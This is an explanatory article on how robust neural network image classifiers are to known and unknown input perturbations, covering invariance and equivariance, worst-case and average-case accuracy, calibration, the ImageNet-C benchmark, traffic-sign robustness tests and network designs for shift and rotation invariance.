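# Robustness of neural network predictions to known and unknown input perturbations

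## What it means for a prediction to be invariant to a change in the input

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable parameters, which a computer tunes on examples until the function maps inputs to the outputs its developers want. A network is robust if it still gives the right output when the input changes in a way that shouldn't matter. For example, a camera image of a stop sign darkens at dusk, blurs when the car moves fast, loses contrast in fog and picks up white specks in snow, but it still shows a stop sign. Any such change to an input, from one shifted pixel to the effects of snowfall, is called a perturbation.

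One line of research on invariance studies adversarial examples, which are inputs altered on purpose to make a network err. In 2013 researchers reported that they could change an image classifier's output by adding a pattern too faint for a person to notice. *The Robustness of Deep Networks* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2017) shows a typical case, in which a leading network of the time labelled a photograph of a whale "turtle" after such an addition. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) reports that there were more than 3,000 papers on adversarial examples by 2020. The other line of research studies damage that nobody designs, such as noise, blur and bad weather. Speech researchers had long worked on street noise and background chatter before vision researchers took up the equivalent problem.

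A perturbation is known if developers can list it, write it as a formula or simulate it before deploying the network, and unknown if nobody described it in advance or used it in training. Methods for the two cases differ a good deal but share a vocabulary, which needs some care because "robustness" can refer to several quite different quantities.

### What ordinary test accuracy leaves out

A classifier f takes an input x (for an image, its pixel values) and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "stop", "yield" or "speed limit 50". It computes a probability for every label and returns the most probable label. That label's probability is the network's confidence.

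Developers start from a training set of N pairs (x, y), where y is the correct label, and from a loss, a number that grows as the output gets worse. The 0-1 loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. This is usually what people care about, but it makes a poor guide for tuning, since a tiny change to the parameters almost never alters it. Training therefore mostly uses the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label: about 0.1 if that probability is 0.9, about 2.3 if it is 0.1. The training procedure adjusts the parameters to lower the average

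(1/N) · Σ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

and the developers then measure accuracy on a test set, images that played no part in training.

Average accuracy on test images does not measure how a network responds to perturbations, and a network can score perfectly by relying on a feature that a tiny perturbation changes. Fawzi and colleagues give a toy example in which one class of images shows a vertical stripe and the other a horizontal stripe. Every pixel is also imperceptibly brighter in the first class and darker by the same amount in the second. A linear classifier can ignore the stripes and classify every image correctly from the brightness offset, but a slight change in the brightness of the whole image can then flip its output. A classifier that uses the direction of the stripe also makes no errors, and its output flips only if the stripe is turned. Both classifiers have 100% test accuracy, so test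 accuracy does not show which one is more robust.

### Invariance and equivariance

Write T for a perturbation, a function that takes an image and returns a changed image, so that T(x) might be the scene x in rain. The perturbation set S is the collection of changes that the requirement covers. It is convenient to let S include the change that does nothing. The classifier is invariant at x if

f(T(x)) = f(x) for every T in S.

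Which changes belong in S is a separate matter, since some changes ought to alter the answer.

For many tasks invariance is the wrong thing to want. A network that draws a box around each sign should move the box ten pixels to the right when the image moves ten pixels to the right. The property here is equivariance,

F(T(x)) = T′(F(x)),

where T′ is the matching change to the output. Perturbing the image and then running the network gives the same result as running the network and then adjusting its output. Invariance is the special case in which T′ does nothing. The textbook chapter *Foundations of Equivariant Deep Learning* sorts vision tasks this way: classification is invariant, whereas marking out objects pixel by pixel, or locating key points, is equivariant.

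Even a classifier needs equivariant internal features. Cohen and Welling (2016) point out in *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks* that if internal features are already invariant, later layers cannot determine whether they are in the right arrangement. Suppose a network has one detector for each letter, and each detector indicates only whether its letter is present somewhere. Then STOP, SPOT and POTS all produce the same features. The network can safely discard the letters' positions only after it has combined the letters.

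The theory of equivariant networks covers symmetries, and the chapter defines a symmetry of a classification task as a reversible change that preserves the label. Rotation is a symmetry in this sense, but fog is not, because no operation can restore the contrast that dense fog has removed. For weather, there is therefore little algebraic theory to supplement the condition f(T(x)) = f(x). Correct predictions also cannot stay invariant to any amount of fog, because thick enough fog turns a stop sign and a yield sign into the same grey image, and no classifier can then be right about both.

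Now take a network that returns "stop" for every input. It is perfectly invariant. Rain, fog, a bucket of paint over the lens, a photograph of a cow in place of the sign: the output never moves. If one sign in ten is a stop sign, this network is right 10% of the time. The same thing happens on a smaller scale with single images, when a network misreads a sign in clear weather and goes on misreading it in the same way under every perturbation; Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, call such inputs "robustly wrong". The useful requirement is that the perturbed input gets the *correct* label:

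f(T(x)) = y for T in S.

A network that is right on the clean image and invariant around it satisfies this automatically.

### All perturbations, the average one, or nearly all

"For T in S" leaves open how many of the T's must succeed. There are three common answers.

- Worst-case accuracy is the share of test images for which f(T(x)) = y holds for every T in S. One failure anywhere in the set counts as a failure for that image.
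- Average-case accuracy is the probability that f(T(x)) = y when one draws a test image at random and also draws T at random from some distribution over S.
- Probabilistic accuracy is the share of test images for which a randomly drawn T leaves the output correct with probability at least 1 − ρ. The tolerance ρ is a number that the developers choose, for example 0.01.

Suppose a car's camera photographs 100 signs, each in four kinds of weather. The network labels 98 correctly in clear weather, 94 in rain, 85 in fog and 88 in snow, and it labels 78 correctly in all four. Exactly one sign, a yield sign, gets the same wrong label in all four, "speed limit 50".

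| Measure | What counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average-case accuracy | every sign in every condition, with equal weights | 91.25% |
| Worst-case accuracy | signs with the right label in all four conditions | 78% |
| Probabilistic accuracy, ρ = 0.25 | signs with the right label in at least three of four | 89% to 94% |
| Consistency | signs with the same label in all four, right or wrong | 79% |

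The average, (98 + 94 + 85 + 88) / 4 = 91.25%, gives the four conditions equal weight. If the weights instead reflect driving that is 90% in clear weather, 6% in rain, 3% in fog and 1% in snow, the same network scores 97.27%, and its lower accuracy in fog barely affects the average. Worst-case accuracy does not depend on these weights.

The 78 has to be measured separately because it can't be calculated from the other four numbers. There are 35 errors in all (2 + 6 + 15 + 12). If they fell on 35 different signs, only 65 signs would be right in every condition. If the errors in the other conditions all fell on the 15 signs that fail in fog, 85 would be. The accuracies by weather condition that most test reports contain are consistent with any number from 65 to 85. The probabilistic figure also depends on how much the errors overlap, so it appears in the table as a range.

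Consistency needs no correct labels, so it is easy to measure on unlabelled video. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) built ImageNet-P, a set of short image sequences in which a photograph slides, tilts, brightens or gathers snow a little at a time over some 30 frames. They measured the flip probability, which is how often the top label changes from one frame to the next. This is an average over pairs of frames, so it is a less strict test than requiring the same label throughout. An 18-layer ResNet, a standard network of the time, changed its label between neighbouring frames 15.6% of the time when only the scale changed slightly. In their tests, adding batch normalization, a common rescaling step inside the network, to one older network made it more accurate on degraded images but less stable on the sequences.

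One can check every case when the set contains four kinds of weather, but not when it contains all images whose pixels differ from x by at most a small amount. Croce and colleagues note that computing the exact worst-case accuracy over such sets is NP-hard, meaning intractable in general, even for a single-layer network. Researchers instead attack the network with an algorithm that searches for perturbations that make it fail. Any failure the search finds is real, but it can miss others, so the accuracy measured this way is an upper bound on worst-case accuracy. Lower bounds come from certificates, which are proofs that no perturbation in the set changes the output, and these bounds are often well below the true value.

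The three measures can differ widely for the same network. Zhang and colleagues report figures for an ordinary ResNet on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The network classifies 94.85% of clean images correctly, but its worst-case accuracy against a standard battery of attacks with small perturbations is 0.0%. Under small *random* noise, the images it had classified correctly stay correct with an average probability of 97.64%, and 89.82% of them stay correct under at least 99% of the noise draws. These last two percentages exclude images that the network misclassified without noise. Over all images, they are roughly 92.6% and 85.2%, not counting any misclassified images that are classified correctly under noise. Zhang and colleagues say that the published code of an earlier study included the misclassified images, so probabilistic figures from different papers are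 not always comparable.

Both 0% and 92.6% correctly describe this network's robustness, and the gap between them is partly explained by geometry. Fawzi and colleagues report theoretical results in which the random noise needed to change a label is about √d times as large as the smallest adversarial perturbation, where d is the number of values in the input. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the factor is about 55. Large changes to an image are harmless in most directions, but in a few directions a very small change causes an error.

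Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) argue for the probabilistic form in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*. They hold that a few rare perturbations cause most of the difficulty of worst-case training, so a network loses ordinary accuracy to guard against them. Their formulation applies to any loss. For each training image, worst-case training uses the largest loss over all perturbations T in S, which adversarial training minimises, and average-case training uses the mean loss. Robey and colleagues use the smallest number u such that the loss exceeds u with probability at most ρ. With 100 equally likely perturbations and ρ = 0.05, this means discarding the five largest losses and using the sixth largest. At ρ = 0, u is the worst-case loss, ignoring perturbations of probability zero. They also prove, for the settings they analyse, that the relaxed requirement needs no more training data than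 ordinary learning, whereas the worst-case requirement can need arbitrarily much. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) restates the framework and results.

Whether a prediction is invariant to "most perturbations" depends on the distribution they are drawn from, and the usual choice, uniform noise in a small box around the image, resembles nothing that happens on a road. It also depends on whether someone is choosing the perturbation. Weather does not search for the direction in which a network fails, so an average-case or probabilistic measure over realistic conditions is probably appropriate. A person with a sticker does search, and a small failure probability ρ offers no reassurance then because the search finds the rare perturbations that cause failure. Even without an adversary, averages can understate the risk. A car approaching a sign through a fog bank takes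 dozens of pictures in the same fog, so the errors tend to occur together and do not cancel out.

### Confidence

A network's confidence matters as well as its label. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) give the example of a car that can slow down or rely on other sensors if it detects that its camera is unreliable. A network is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so about 80 of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8 should be correct.

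To measure the mismatch, one sorts the predictions into bins by confidence. Within each bin one takes the average confidence and the share of correct labels, and then averages the gaps, giving each bin a weight in proportion to the number of predictions in it:

calibration error = Σ (predictions in bin / all predictions) · |accuracy in bin − confidence in bin|

The network gets 85 of the 100 signs in fog right. Suppose its average confidence is 0.99 on 80 of the 100, of which it gets 72 (90%) right, and 0.79 on the other 20, of which it gets 13 (65%) right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.09 and 0.14. Weighted by the share of signs in each group, they give a calibration error of 0.8 × 0.09 + 0.2 × 0.14 = 0.10, so the network is overconfident by ten percentage points. For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues also describe a stricter variant that uses only the largest gap, here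 0.14.

A classifier can have low calibration error and still be poor. For example, if one sign in ten is a stop sign, a network that always predicts "stop" with confidence 0.10 is perfectly calibrated, but it is wrong on 90% of signs.

In 2017 the common fault was overconfidence. Guo and colleagues compared a small network from the 1990s, whose confidence closely matched its accuracy, with a 110-layer ResNet that was more accurate but far too confident. They suggest that this happens because, once a network labels nearly every training image correctly, training can still lower the cross-entropy loss by pushing the probabilities closer to 1. Later work showed that size alone does not determine calibration. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that some newer families of image classifiers were both highly accurate and well calibrated, and Croce and colleagues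 found marked underconfidence in networks trained against attacks. Rescaling the probabilities using a held-out set of images can correct either fault after training. But the correction methods that Guo and colleagues test assume that the held-out images and the later ones come from the same distribution. A perturbation breaks this assumption, so a network calibrated on images taken in sunshine may not be calibrated on images taken in fog.

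### ImageNet-C

For average-case accuracy under ordinary degradation, the standard yardstick is the other benchmark in the 2019 paper by Hendrycks and Dietterich, ImageNet-C. It starts from the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and applies 15 corruptions by computer:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
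- weather: snow, frost, fog and changed brightness
- digital: changed contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each of the 15 corruption types comes in five severities, so every photograph has 75 corrupted versions. Where possible, the corruption also varies within a severity. For instance, each image gets a new fog pattern, so that a network cannot succeed by learning one particular pattern.

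Some corruptions are much harder than others at the same nominal severity, and a plain average would let the hard ones dominate. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide by the errors of a fixed reference network, AlexNet, which dates from 2012. For a given corruption c,

CE(c) = (sum of the network's error rates over the five severities) / (sum of AlexNet's error rates over the five severities).

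The mean corruption error, mCE, is the average of the 15 values of CE. AlexNet scores 100% by construction, and lower is better.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a new network has error rates of 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80% in fog at severities one to five, which add up to 300, and AlexNet has 60, 68, 77, 85 and 90%, which add up to 380. Then CE(fog) = 300/380, or about 79%. Suppose also that the newer network errs on 20% of clean images and AlexNet on 44%. Over the five severities, fog then adds 200 points of error to the newer network (300 − 5 × 20) and 160 to AlexNet (380 − 5 × 44). The ratio of these increases, 125%, is the *relative* corruption error. The newer network has a lower error rate in fog only because it has a lower error rate on clean images, and fog reduces its accuracy more than AlexNet's.

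ResNet-50, a widely used network from 2015, had a clean error rate of 23.9%, compared with AlexNet's 43.5%. Its mean corruption error (mCE) was 76.7%, and its relative mCE was 105.0%. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that from AlexNet to ResNet "corruption robustness in itself has barely changed", and that the gains came mostly from better accuracy on clean images. DenseNet-121, whose layers reuse the features of earlier layers, was one exception. It was slightly worse than ResNet-50 on clean images (25.6% error) but better on corrupted ones, with an mCE of 73.4% and a relative mCE of 92.8%.

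Two cautions apply to any mCE figure. It gives the 15 corruptions equal weight, so it estimates performance in a world where frosted glass is as common as fog. And since it is an average, it cannot reveal whether the same photographs fail every time or different ones do. (The leaderboard that Croce and colleagues maintain skips the division by AlexNet and reports plain accuracy over all types and severities, so its corruption scores are not mCE values.)

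### Where "known" stops

Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the 15 corruptions, because a network trained on them would get a score that overstates its robustness to degradation in general. For tuning, they supply four further corruptions, one for each category: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter on the lens and changed colour saturation. Under these rules, researchers know what the test contains, but the network has not been trained on it. The benchmark thus uses known perturbations as stand-ins for unknown ones. How well this works depends on how closely the unknown perturbations resemble the 15, which the benchmark cannot measure.

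A perturbation can also be known in one respect and unknown in another. For example, developers who have simulated fog down to a visibility of 100 metres may then meet fog at 40 metres, a known type of perturbation at an unknown severity. Zhang and colleagues tested a simple version of this by training a network on images with uniform random noise, then measuring how often the images it classified correctly when clean were still classified correctly under noise. The rate was 99.12% at noise of size 0.03 (on a brightness scale from 0 to 1), 90.92% at 0.08, and 70.48% at 0.12. With Gaussian noise of size 0.12, it fell to 49.32%. Most people would describe all four tests as "random pixel noise", but a developer who wrote "robust to noise" in the specification would have been right about the first test and badly wrong about the last.

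Corruptions can also occur together. The 15 corruptions form 105 pairs, and with five severities for each member that makes 2,625 double corruptions, not counting triples or differences in the order of application. If f(T₁(x)) = f(x) and f(T₂(x)) = f(x) for every x, then f(T₁(T₂(x))) = f(T₂(x)) = f(x), so the network is also invariant to the combination. But testing each corruption separately doesn't check the effect of T₁ at T₂(x), which this argument requires. For example, a rain test adds rain to photographs taken in clear weather, not to foggy ones. A network can therefore pass both the rain test and the fog test but fail when rain and fog occur together, even though its developers had listed and simulated both conditions.

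## Choosing which changes should leave the answer the same

The requirement f(T(x)) = y for every T in the perturbation set S assumes that y is still the correct label of T(x). This assumption is about what the images mean, so testing the network cannot check it. A stop sign rotated by five degrees is still a stop sign, but a mirrored "turn left" arrow is a "turn right" arrow, so a network that still outputs "turn left" is wrong. Fog preserves the label only up to some thickness, and no formula for fog specifies that limit.

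Let O(x) be the label that a careful person would give to x, or "no label" if the person cannot tell. A network can fail in two opposite ways. It is too sensitive if O(T(x)) = O(x) but the output changes. It is too invariant if people would give T(x) a different label from x but the output stays the same. Most research on adversarial examples concerns excessive sensitivity. The accuracy measures in the previous section cannot detect excessive invariance, because they compare the output for T(x) with the old label. If S contains a change that alters the meaning, they count the old label as correct even though it is now wrong.

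### Different pictures, identical outputs

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, built an image classifier that can run backwards. It turns an image into a list of as many numbers as the image contains, then computes its class probabilities from only the first 1,000, one per class. They combined the class numbers from one photograph with the remaining numbers from another and ran the network in reverse. The resulting image looked like the second photograph, but the network gave it exactly the same probabilities as the first. The classifier was about as accurate as an 18-layer ResNet. A search for such images produced nearly the same effect in an ordinary 152-layer ResNet.

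They attribute this to cross-entropy training, which encourages a network to find enough evidence to predict the training labels but not to use the remaining evidence. To test this, they added one pixel to each image in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and let the pixel's position encode the digit. A ResNet made no errors on the training images but misclassified 73.80% of digits on images without the extra pixel. An extra loss term that penalises class information in the ignored numbers reduced the reversible network's error on this test from 57.09% to 34.73%, which is still high for handwritten digits.

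### A radius larger than half the distance

Many requirements define S by the size of the change. They require the label to stay the same when each pixel changes by at most r, called the radius, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. The distance between two images here is the largest difference at any pixel.

Suppose image a shows a stop sign, image b shows a yield sign, and they are a distance D apart. Averaging them pixel by pixel gives an image m that is D/2 from each. If r is larger than D/2, then m is within the radius of both, so f(m) must be both "stop" and "yield". No function can do this, so every network fails the requirement at a or at b. If r is at least D, then b is within the radius of a, and a network that meets the requirement at a must misclassify the unaltered image b.

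Fog makes this problem worse. In a simple model, fog replaces each pixel with t × (scene) + (1 − t) × (grey), which shrinks all differences between two scenes by the factor t. If the two signs differ by 0.8 in clear air and t = 0.05, they differ by only 0.04 in fog. A classifier that distinguishes the signs can tolerate noise only up to half their difference, which is 0.4 in clear air and 0.02 in this fog. It can therefore tolerate camera noise of 0.03 per pixel in clear air but not in this fog, so developers have to set the ranges for fog and noise together.

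A person might see m as a blur of two signs and give it no label. In that case, the requirement should not have included m.

### Asking people what the altered images show

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, tested whether the radii commonly used on MNIST preserve which digit people see. Their algorithm takes a test digit, finds the closest training digit of another class after small rotations and shifts, and alters the first digit towards the second within a fixed limit. They made 100 images this way for each type of limit, and one researcher made 50 more by hand in an image editor. Forty people labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the people agreed on a new label. Everyone gave the same label to 98 out of 100 unaltered digits.

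| Limit on the change | Made by | Images to which people gave a new label |
|---|---|---|
| Few pixels (about 26 on average in successful cases) | algorithm | 55% |
| 0.3 per pixel | algorithm | 21% |
| 0.3 per pixel | hand | 26% |
| 0.4 per pixel | algorithm | 37% |
| 0.4 per pixel | hand | 88% |

They then ran several networks on the images whose label had changed. On the few-pixel images, an ordinary network agreed with the new human label 80% of the time, and the networks built for robustness agreed between 27% and 58% of the time. At 0.3 per pixel, the ordinary network agreed on 33%, and a network trained against attacks of that size agreed on none. Those last two figures come from few images, but when the researchers trained a series of networks, the ones with a larger training radius also agreed with people less often.

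One network has a proof that it keeps the correct label on at least 87% of test digits under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the algorithm's 100 images at that limit, the network's output matched the original label 96% of the time and the human label 63% of the time. On the handmade images it agreed with people 12% of the time, as expected if it always returned the original digit. The proof is mathematically correct, but the set of images it covers includes many that people read as other digits.

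Such a network can still score well on the test set because MNIST digits are centred and straightened, so the dataset may contain no images like the altered ones. A better measure of distance would help, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding one is as hard as the original task. If every image were closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class, one could classify perfectly by copying the label of the nearest known image. Ordinary distance measures fall well short of this. In one of their examples, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple changes the image no more, by the sum of squared pixel differences, than adding random noise that nobody notices. They expect this problem wherever the objects are small. A distant stop sign, for example, fills very few pixels.

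The experiment covers only handwritten digits, which Tramèr and colleagues chose because they were the only vision task on which networks could withstand large changes. Benchmarks on photographs typically use radii of 4/255 or 8/255, at most about a tenth of the MNIST values. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which changes of 25/255 reliably misled people on CIFAR-10, so a radius about three times 8/255 does not preserve most labels there, though 8/255 itself probably does.

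### What robustness costs on clean images

Training a model to be robust may reduce its accuracy even when every perturbation in the set preserves the label. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues prove this for an artificial task in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018). The label y is +1 or −1. The input has one strong feature, which equals y in 95% of cases, and d weak features, each with mean ηy and standard deviation 1. If d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, one weak feature is almost useless by itself, but the average of all 10,000 has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign matches y more than 99% of the time.

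If an adversary can shift every feature by 0.06, the weak features can be given mean −0.03y, and their average is then wrong more than 99% of the time. The strong feature barely moves. In 95% of attacked inputs, the strong feature points to the correct label and the weak ones point away from it. In 5% of clean inputs, the strong feature is wrong and the weak ones are right. These two groups look exactly alike, so a classifier that gets one right gets the other wrong. Each percentage point of clean accuracy it gives up can therefore add at most 95/5 = 19 points of accuracy under attack. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% under attack, and one with 96% has at most 76%. Using only the strong feature gives 95% on both. More data doesn't change this limit, because it comes from the distribution itself.

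The proof shows that such a conflict can exist, but not that it exists for road signs. If any two images of different classes are more than 2r apart, labelling each input by its nearest known image is always correct, both on clean images and on perturbations up to size r, so a loss of clean accuracy isn't inevitable. The effect on clean accuracy also depends on the amount of training data. In experiments by Tsipras and colleagues, adversarial training (training on the worst perturbation that a search can find) raised clean accuracy when training images were scarce, most clearly on MNIST, and lowered it when they were plentiful. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) summarises work in which additional unlabelled images improved the tradeoff between clean and robust accuracy. *Robust Alignment* (2026) still calls the tradeoff an inherent flaw of adversarial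 training, but notes theoretical papers that cast doubt on whether robustness has to reduce clean accuracy.

The other reply concerns the labels. In the artificial task, an attacked input of class +1 looks like a clean input that almost certainly belongs to class −1. Calling +1 correct is a decision that the data cannot justify. It is reasonable if the weak features are like faint pixel patterns that people ignore, but not if they carry the meaning. Tsipras and colleagues call the right perturbation set "a domain specific question".

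Recent measurements still show a large gap between accuracy on clean and attacked images. In *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026), a large network trained on a mix of clean and attacked CIFAR-10 images reached 94.19% accuracy on clean images and 48.27% on images attacked at a radius of 8/255. Training with a larger share of clean images raised clean accuracy to 94.56% and lowered attacked accuracy to 46.63%. In a smaller network, the same change raised clean accuracy from 92.08% to 92.77% and attacked accuracy from 43.45% to 44.85%. Differences this small may be partly chance, but they don't suggest that the two accuracies trade off at a fixed rate.

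Some of the lost clean accuracy may not be worth keeping. *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) argues that a network can raise its accuracy on a fixed distribution by using any correlation in it, including ones that don't hold in other data. The extra pixel in the MNIST test is an extreme case. A network that ignores it will misread a few sloppy digits that the pixel would have identified, but will still work when the pixel is removed. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) found that training with small pixel perturbations on moderately biased data can improve accuracy after the bias changes.

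Tsipras and colleagues also expected robust networks to resemble human vision more closely, since people ignore small pixel changes too, and this is partly right. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) tested how well people could classify images generated so that a network responds to them alike. People did better with images from a robust network than with those from a standard one, but the robust network's invariances were still idiosyncratic. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports marked mismatches with human judgements among ImageNet networks trained for a radius of 4/255. A good robustness score therefore can't replace a comparison with human judgements.

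### Writing a requirement for traffic signs

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) and the Zurich company LatticeFlow tested two networks on a German dataset of traffic-sign photographs in 43 classes (Berghoff, Bielik and colleagues, 2021, *Robustness testing of AI systems*). One network, pretrained on ImageNet, had 99.0% accuracy on unperturbed images, and the other, smaller and trained from scratch, had 97.4%.

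A requirement of this kind starts with a transformation that occurs on roads or in cameras, such as rotation, blur or a change of brightness. The transformation must not change the correct label, so Berghoff and colleagues mirrored only signs whose class stays the same when flipped.

The next step is to set the range of changes over which the answer should stay the same. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (2022) offers a procedure based on experiments with people. The procedure groups pairs of original and transformed images by how much the transformation visibly changes them, then measures how well people classify each group. The range ends where a statistical test shows that people perform significantly worse than they do on the originals. A second limit is set where people's answers stop matching the ones they gave for the originals. These limits are a minimum, since a camera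 system may read signs that people cannot. If neither people nor any system can read the sign, the system should decline to answer.

The last step is to search the range for a failure. Berghoff and colleagues report worst-case accuracies over the range, excluding images that the network gets wrong before any change.

| Transformation | Trained from scratch | Pre-trained on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
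| Hue | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| Rotation | 97.6% | 99.5% |
| Gaussian noise | 95.5% | 98.8% |
| Brightness, whole image | 93.9% | 96.6% |
| Scaling | 89.0% | 96.9% |
| A limited number of pixels, changed freely | 61.3% | 96.8% |
| Every pixel, changed slightly | 53.5% | 2.1% |
| Brightness, varying across the image | 37.4% | 56.1% |
| One sticker on the sign | 33.8% | 27.2% |

Both networks had trained on randomly rotated and recoloured images, and Berghoff and colleagues think this partly explains the high scores at the top of the table. The two brightness rows show that a robustness requirement should specify whether brightness may change unevenly across the sign. Scores fall by 40 points or more when some parts may brighten while others darken, as in patchy sunlight. The pre-trained network is better in most rows but almost completely fails in one, so no single row is representative of the others.

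The low scores need the same check that Tramèr and colleagues applied to digits. A sticker over the first digit of a speed limit may leave a sign that nobody can read, and the range should exclude such cases. Berghoff and colleagues caution that they trained both networks with very limited resources and that carmakers' systems should do better on average.

They also tested pairs of transformations. In one case, the score was 94.7% for shifting the image, 93.0% for scaling it and 85.5% for doing both. At most 5.3% + 7.0% = 12.3% of the images failed at least one of the single tests, but 14.5% failed the combined test. So at least 2.2% passed both single tests and failed only the combined one.

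## Building invariance into the network or its input

Developers who know a perturbation in advance can sometimes design a network so that the perturbation cannot change its output, regardless of the training data. This invariance can be exact for shifts and 90-degree rotations of the image, though it can take a lot of computation. Only approximate methods exist for fog, rain and snow, and they remove traces of the weather either inside the network or from the image before recognition.

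### Why a one-pixel shift can change the label

Many image classifiers are convolutional networks. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, over the image. At each position it multiplies the weights by the values underneath and adds up the products. The resulting feature map has high values where the image resembles the filter's pattern. If the image moves three pixels to the right, so does the feature map, which makes the layer equivariant to shifts. If the network then adds up the whole map (global pooling), a shift changes the order of the terms but not their sum. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, point out that a network built only from such steps is invariant to shifts of any image, including images unlike its training data.

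Most networks also shrink their feature maps to save computation, which invalidates this argument. Max-pooling in pairs, for example, halves the length of a signal by keeping the larger value of each pair. The signal 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 has the pairs (0,0), (1,1), (0,0) and (1,1), so the output is 0 1 0 1. Shifting the signal left by one place, with wraparound at the ends, gives 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 0. Every pair now contains a 1, so the output is 1 1 1 1. The sum of the output rises from 2 to 4, so global pooling no longer removes the effect of the shift.

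A shift by two places avoids this problem because the pairs stay together. Each further halving doubles the shift needed for an exact match. In InceptionResNetV2, one of the networks Azulay and Weiss tested, the total reduction factor is 60 in each direction, so they expect exact invariance for only one in 3,600 shifts.

They measured the consequences on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. When they shrank a photograph, placed it on a black background and moved it by one pixel, the top label changed in up to about 30% of cases. With ordinary crops the label changed less often, for example in 5% of cases for one version of VGG16 and 14% for one version of ResNet-50. The networks had all trained on randomly shifted crops, but they were stable mainly on images that resembled their training photographs, in which the object tends to be large and central, unlike a distant road sign.

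### Blurring before shrinking

Signal engineers have long known to blur a signal before discarding samples, because otherwise fine detail turns into false coarse patterns (aliasing). Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, applied this to max-pooling by splitting it into two steps and inserting a blur between them. The first step takes the larger of each value and its right-hand neighbour at every position, and the second discards every other value. The table shows the example with a blur that weights three neighbouring values by ¼, ½ and ¼.

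| Step | Original signal | Shifted by one place |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 | 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 0 |
| Larger of each two neighbours | 0 1 1 1 0 1 1 1 | 1 1 1 0 1 1 1 0 |
| Every second value, no blur | 0 1 0 1 (sum 2) | 1 1 1 1 (sum 4) |
| Every second value, after the blur | 0.5 1 0.5 1 (sum 3) | 0.75 0.75 0.75 0.75 (sum 3) |

Zhang measured how often a network gives the same label to two random shifts of the same ImageNet photograph. A five-value blur raised this consistency from 89.20% to 91.31% for ResNet-50, and raised accuracy from 76.16% to 77.04%. A ResNet with twice as many layers and no blur had a consistency of only 89.81%. On a smaller network, the widest blur Zhang tried increased the running time by 12.3%.

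The blurred network also did somewhat better on the ImageNet-C corruptions. Its error rate in simulated fog fell from 54.6% to 51.8%, about three times the improvement on clean images. In snow the error rate fell by 0.9 points, no more than on clean images, and under motion blur it rose slightly.

Azulay and Weiss tested Zhang's networks and found that a one-pixel shift still changed the label in about 15% of cases when the photograph was smaller than in training. They attribute this to the nonlinear steps that follow the blur. In their example, blurring a single bright point and discarding every second value gives either 0 4 4 0 or 1 6 1 0, depending on the point's position. Both sum to 8, but if the next layer sets everything below 5 to zero, the sums become 0 and 6. *Frequency Pooling* (2021) replaces the blur with a filter that keeps only the low frequencies, and proves that this pooling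 layer is equivariant to shifts. But Azulay and Weiss report a similar counterexample for an ideal version of such a filter, so an equivariant pooling layer does not guarantee that the whole network is invariant to shifts.

Azulay and Weiss obtained exact invariance by never shrinking the feature maps. Their network was about 80% accurate on CIFAR-10, similar to its ordinary counterpart, but they think the method requires too much computation for large images. *Lost in Translation* (2024) concludes that modern networks still handle small, realistic transformations poorly.

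### Filters in every orientation

An ordinary convolutional layer is not equivariant to rotation. A filter that detects vertical edges no longer responds to those edges once the image is rotated by 90 degrees. Cohen and Welling solve this for any group of transformations, meaning a collection in which doing two transformations in a row gives another member, and which contains a transformation that undoes each member. Rotations by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees form a group. For example, a rotation by 180 degrees followed by one by 270 is the same as a rotation by 90, and a rotation by 270 undoes one by 90.

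In the first layer of a network that is equivariant to quarter-turns, each filter runs over the image in four orientations, 90 degrees apart, and produces four feature maps. If the image turns by 90 degrees, each map turns with it and the four maps change places in a cycle. Filters in later layers read all four maps, so rotating one of these filters means turning its weights and also shifting them to the next map in the cycle. After the last convolution, the network keeps the largest of the four values at each position, which does not depend on the order of the maps. Global pooling then makes the output invariant to quarter-turns. *Rotation Equivariant CNNs for Digital Pathology* (2018) uses the same design for microscope images, which have no natural "up", and adds mirrored versions of each filter to make groups of eight maps.

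Cohen and Welling tested this on handwritten digits rotated by arbitrary angles. An ordinary network misread 5.03% of them, while a group-equivariant network with about the same number of adjustable weights misread 2.28%. A version that took the largest value over the four orientations after every layer misread 3.21%, so discarding arrangement too early added 0.93 percentage points to the error.

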